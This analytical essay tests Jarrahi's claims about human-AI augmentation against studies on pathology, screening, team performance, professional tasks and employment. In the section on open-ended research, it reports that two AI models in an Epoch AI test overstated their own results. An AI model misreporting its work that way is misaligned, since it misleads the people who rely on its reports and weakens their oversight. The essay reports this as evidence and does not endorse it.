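He could reply that a partnership doesn't have to stay with one task. The reviewer could move to harder cases, such as loans to new kinds of business, while the model takes over the ones it has learned. Jarrahi has made part of this reply by advising firms to build their employees' capabilities while they automate tasks, which is close to Raisch and Krakowski's recommendation to manage automation and augmentation together. His advice to reserve some tasks for people would also leave the bank with someone to call on in the recession. But he cannot guarantee a supply of harder cases, and if the model learns those just as quickly, the reviewer will soon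 have to move again.

### Interchangeable workers

Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about platform businesses, objects to augmentation because of what it can do to workers. In *Slow-burn AI* he argues that a tool can make every worker better at a job and still leave the skilled ones worse off. Felling trees with an axe took years of practice. The chainsaw helped novices far more than experts, so many more people could do the work and the experts lost their wage premium.

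He sees the same pattern in a study of consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. With AI, those who had scored in the lower half improved the quality of their work by 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the upper half. If a firm can get nearly the same report from either group, it has less reason to pay the stronger consultants more.

Choudary thinks online platforms make this worse. London's taxi drivers spent years learning the streets, and then map software gave that knowledge to anyone with a phone, which made new drivers much better at the work. Uber combined the maps with a market that set fares and assigned rides. People still did the driving, but they also lost control over price and over which jobs to accept.

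Choudary's next step does depend on AI catching up. Unlike a chainsaw, an AI system can learn from the people who use it. He expects it to learn their skill first, and then their judgment as platforms record more of each interaction. This is the shrinking list argument again, with workers supplying the training data.

He calls the loss of the skill premium inevitable but allows two exceptions. Skilled workers may find new uses for AI and move into new skills, or AI may develop in ways that particularly benefit them. Lichtenberg sets out the case that cheaper legal services would bring in more clients and so create work for more lawyers, though he warns that first-year associates might lose out even if partners gained.

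Jarrahi could reply with Choudary's first exception. Workers are interchangeable when the tool supplies the expertise, but less so when they build their own, including knowledge of their particular organisation. He has made this argument when warning about disaugmentation.

Jarrahi has not answered the part of this case about pay and bargaining power. One of his own examples is a customer-support system that learned from a firm's best employees. The firm gains, and so do the weaker employees, who can now give better answers. But the best employees have passed on what set them apart, and the arrangement doesn't entitle them to any of the gain. He asks executives to track decision quality, skills and dependence on AI, but a firm could do well on all three while paying its experts less.

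## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

If people and AI have lasting complementary strengths, a team of both should outperform AI alone and keep doing so as AI improves. Jarrahi's supporting figures come from cancer diagnosis.

### The lymph-node figures

In LaFaro's February 2024 profile, Jarrahi cites a "recent study" of lymph-node images in which AI had an error rate of 7.5 per cent, pathologists 3.5 per cent and the two together 0.5 per cent. The figures date from June 2016, when Wang, Khosla and colleagues published *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, which described a system that had won a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The White House repeated the figures as plain error rates that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

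Wang and colleagues measured how well each reader ranked the slides, and each "error rate" is the gap between the reader's score and 1. The score is the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. The AI scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. The combination's 0.5 per cent "error rate" cannot be the share of slides it got wrong, because the test had 130 slides and 0.5 per cent of 130 is less than one slide. Khosla added to the confusion in Harvard Medical School's *Better Together* by describing the first two scores as 92 and 96 per cent accuracy.

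The "pathologists" were one person, who spent about 30 hours on the slides. Eleven others, who worked at a roughly normal pace and took about two hours for the whole set, averaged only 0.81.

Even so, the figures are useful for seeing what a team has to do. Suppose they were ordinary error rates and the two readers made mistakes independently. Both would then be wrong in 0.075 × 0.035 of cases, or about 0.26 per cent. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

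| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 8,926 |
| Only the AI wrong | 724 |
| Only the pathologist wrong | 324 |
| Both wrong | 26 |

When the pathologist and the AI are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, so nobody notices the error. In 1,048 cases they disagree, and someone has to choose between them. A hospital that always sided with the pathologist would still make 350 errors. To get down to 50, it could choose wrongly in only 24 of the 1,048 disagreements. Reducing errors that far therefore requires the two to make different mistakes and someone to know which of them to believe when they disagree.

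Wang and colleagues found that the errors of the AI and the pathologist were not strongly correlated. But they combined the two sets of predictions afterwards, so the pathologist never had to look at the AI's answer and decide whether to trust it, which is the hard part of working with AI.

The advantage of combining AI with a pathologist also shrank quickly. By November 2016, a later entry from Harvard Medical School and MIT, where Wang and colleagues worked, had scored 0.994 without a pathologist.

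### Later tests on the same task

In *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes* (2018), Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues at Google had six pathologists read 70 slides with and without AI assistance, at least four weeks apart. The software outlined suspicious regions, and the researchers limited how many doubtful ones it could show so that false alarms would not distract the pathologists. Assisted pathologists were more accurate than either the software or pathologists alone. They caught 91 per cent of micrometastases (tumour deposits no more than 2 millimetres across), compared with 83 per cent unassisted. This is much better evidence for Jarrahi's case than the figures he cites, though it comes from the company that built the software.

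A Dutch hospital then tried a commercial program on real patients. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 190 specimens without random assignment. Pathologists found 7 of 14 micrometastases without the program and 8 of 10 with it. The program alone marked 23 of the 24. In one of the two cases that assisted pathologists missed, the program had outlined the tumour cells, but the pathologist overlooked them.

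That result does not establish that AI alone does better, because the program also marked blood vessels and other harmless tissue. Pathologists had about ten marks to review on each slide, and they recognised the false alarms easily. A hospital that treated every mark as cancer would misdiagnose many healthy patients. A fair comparison would require the program to give a final yes or no on every specimen, including the healthy ones. Still, the pathologist's contribution had changed a good deal since 2016, from finding tumours to dismissing false alarms.

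In the newest of these studies, *AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026), six pathologists read 172 slides and averaged 93.3 per cent accuracy both with and without the same company's software. With the software, their average time per slide fell from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds. That saving matters where pathologists are scarce, but it does not show that people and AI make better diagnoses together. A chemical stain that highlights tumour cells raised accuracy to 97.3 per cent.

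### Do people with AI beat AI alone?

A team passes the joint-performance test if it outperforms the better of its two members working alone. The test is strict because, if the team did no better than that member, an organisation that cares only about the result could use that member alone and avoid the trouble of combining the two.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied the joint-performance test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. Many studies compare assisted people only with unassisted people, so they report a benefit even where the AI alone would have done better than the team.

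The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where AI was better, the team fell 0.54 below AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same set-up for different tasks. In identifying birds, AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people only 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

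This is a serious problem for Jarrahi's descriptive claim. If a later model identified 95 per cent of the birds, the same people would be in the position of the hotel-review readers, and their help would probably make the results worse even if they had lost no skill. The result agrees with the history of centaur chess.

How well people and AI performed together depended on how the experimenters arranged the work. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but too uncertain to rely on. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options. The average gain in creative tasks was 0.19, which could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks was statistically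 significant. Most of the experiments predate the generative AI that Jarrahi now writes about.

Jarrahi's best reply comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the same experiments. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants learned whether their answers were right. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback, which left little room for the gradual learning that Jarrahi's case relies on.

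Teams with feedback averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better member, and teams without it averaged 0.17 below, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Those teams averaged 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. This fits Jarrahi's view and suggests that explanations do little good unless people can find out when they are wrong. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. In the three studies detailed enough to track learning, participants who had useful signals learned to go along with AI that outperformed them. That is sensible, but on its own it raises a team only to the AI's level.

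Breast screening offers a test closer to the separate assessments Jarrahi recommends. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) studied 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system read each woman's scans, and radiologists discussed any scan that at least one reader had flagged. This let the researchers compare different combinations:

| Readers | Cancers found |
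|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

A radiologist working with the AI found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, but the AI alone would have called back many fewer women for needless further tests. Whether the team was better overall depends on how many needless recalls one extra cancer is worth, and more data would not settle that. The results for "AI alone" also slightly overstate what the AI can do without people, because radiologists still discussed the scans it flagged.

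Doctors have had less to add in written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide how to manage five cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent and the others 35.7 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so there was no sign that their input improved its results. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. However, a written case leaves out the patient, whom a doctor might examine or question further.

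### Can AI do the work he reserves for people?

Jarrahi told LaFaro that "creativity and critical thinking are still ours". One test of this claim is whether AI can complete whole professional projects. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if judges find its work at least as good as the human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

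An agent that fails on most projects still needs someone to check its work, but a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with a stable list of human strengths. However, the index leaves out work that matters to Jarrahi. People have already decided what each project is and written the brief, and the index excludes work that requires discussion with the client. It therefore measures how well AI carries out a request after people have dealt with any equivocality.

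AI has done worse at open-ended research. For its October 2026 report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results, so they failed at critical thinking as well as invention. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality. The test is good evidence that people still had an advantage in late 2026. However, it covers only one problem, and most knowledge workers could not have found the solution that expert researchers did.

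Jarrahi also told LaFaro that technology "cannot understand emotional intelligence the way we can". In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, with questions such as how someone in a described situation feels or what would help. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. If emotional intelligence means knowing the right answer to such questions, AI already has more of it than most people. But the tests describe the situation in words and offer a choice of responses. A manager must first notice that an employee is upset, and the employee may care that a person noticed.

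### How his predictions have fared

In the profile by the UNC School of Information and Library Science from about 2024, Jarrahi expected hallucination, in which AI makes up information, to diminish but called it "an inherent problem with these systems". So far he has been right that it would persist, as the invented references he listed in 2026 show. It is less clear that hallucination is inherent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because common tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and that a model could avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

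Jarrahi also thought there could be an "AI winter", in which disappointed users lose interest. He gave no date and did not say it was likely, so he has not been proved wrong, but nothing like it has happened. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Jarrahi was closer to right in expecting "an evolution, not a revolution" in business practice, since companies have changed much more slowly than the models.

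Jarrahi suggests that preschool teachers and tutors are AI-proof, but the two jobs are very different. Small children need someone to look after them, which a chatbot cannot do. Tutoring no longer looks like a safe example. Kestin and colleagues (2025) found in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that Harvard physics students learned more, and in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than in a well-taught class. However, the study did not compare the AI with a human tutor, and Harvard students may need less encouragement to keep working than most.

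### What happens to jobs and skills

Jarrahi's customer-support example matches a system that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They followed 5,172 support agents as a company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved most in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse support.

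The novices also seem to have learned from the software. When it went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before its introduction. This counts against assuming that suggested replies must stop people learning, one of Jarrahi's examples of disaugmentation. It doesn't show whether the agents learned to handle the complex cases he worries about. The researchers also didn't test the software without agents, so the study supports augmentation only in comparison with unaided people.

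Firms may not hire more novices even if AI helps those who already have a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to track employment in occupations with different exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment had fallen 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and employment held up where they used it to augment their work.

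That pattern supports Jarrahi's view that the choice between automation and augmentation matters to workers. It is weaker evidence that employers are free to choose, since some tasks may be easier to automate. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could account for part of the fall, although the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Jarrahi worries about what junior consultants fail to learn, but if AI is the main cause of the fall, the danger to expertise begins earlier, when firms stop hiring juniors to train.

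For people who already have expertise, the most direct evidence comes from Ehsan and colleagues (2026), who studied cancer specialists using AI over a year. The specialists' work became more efficient at first, but the researchers also found what they call "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgment that the specialists did not notice straight away. This closely matches Jarrahi's account of disaugmentation, including his warning that the usual measures would miss it. The evidence is largely qualitative, so it shows how the loss happens better than how common or large it is. It also concerns experts, who had judgment to lose, whereas the support agents who gained most were beginners. AI may therefore help beginners become competent while eroding the expertise of more advanced workers.
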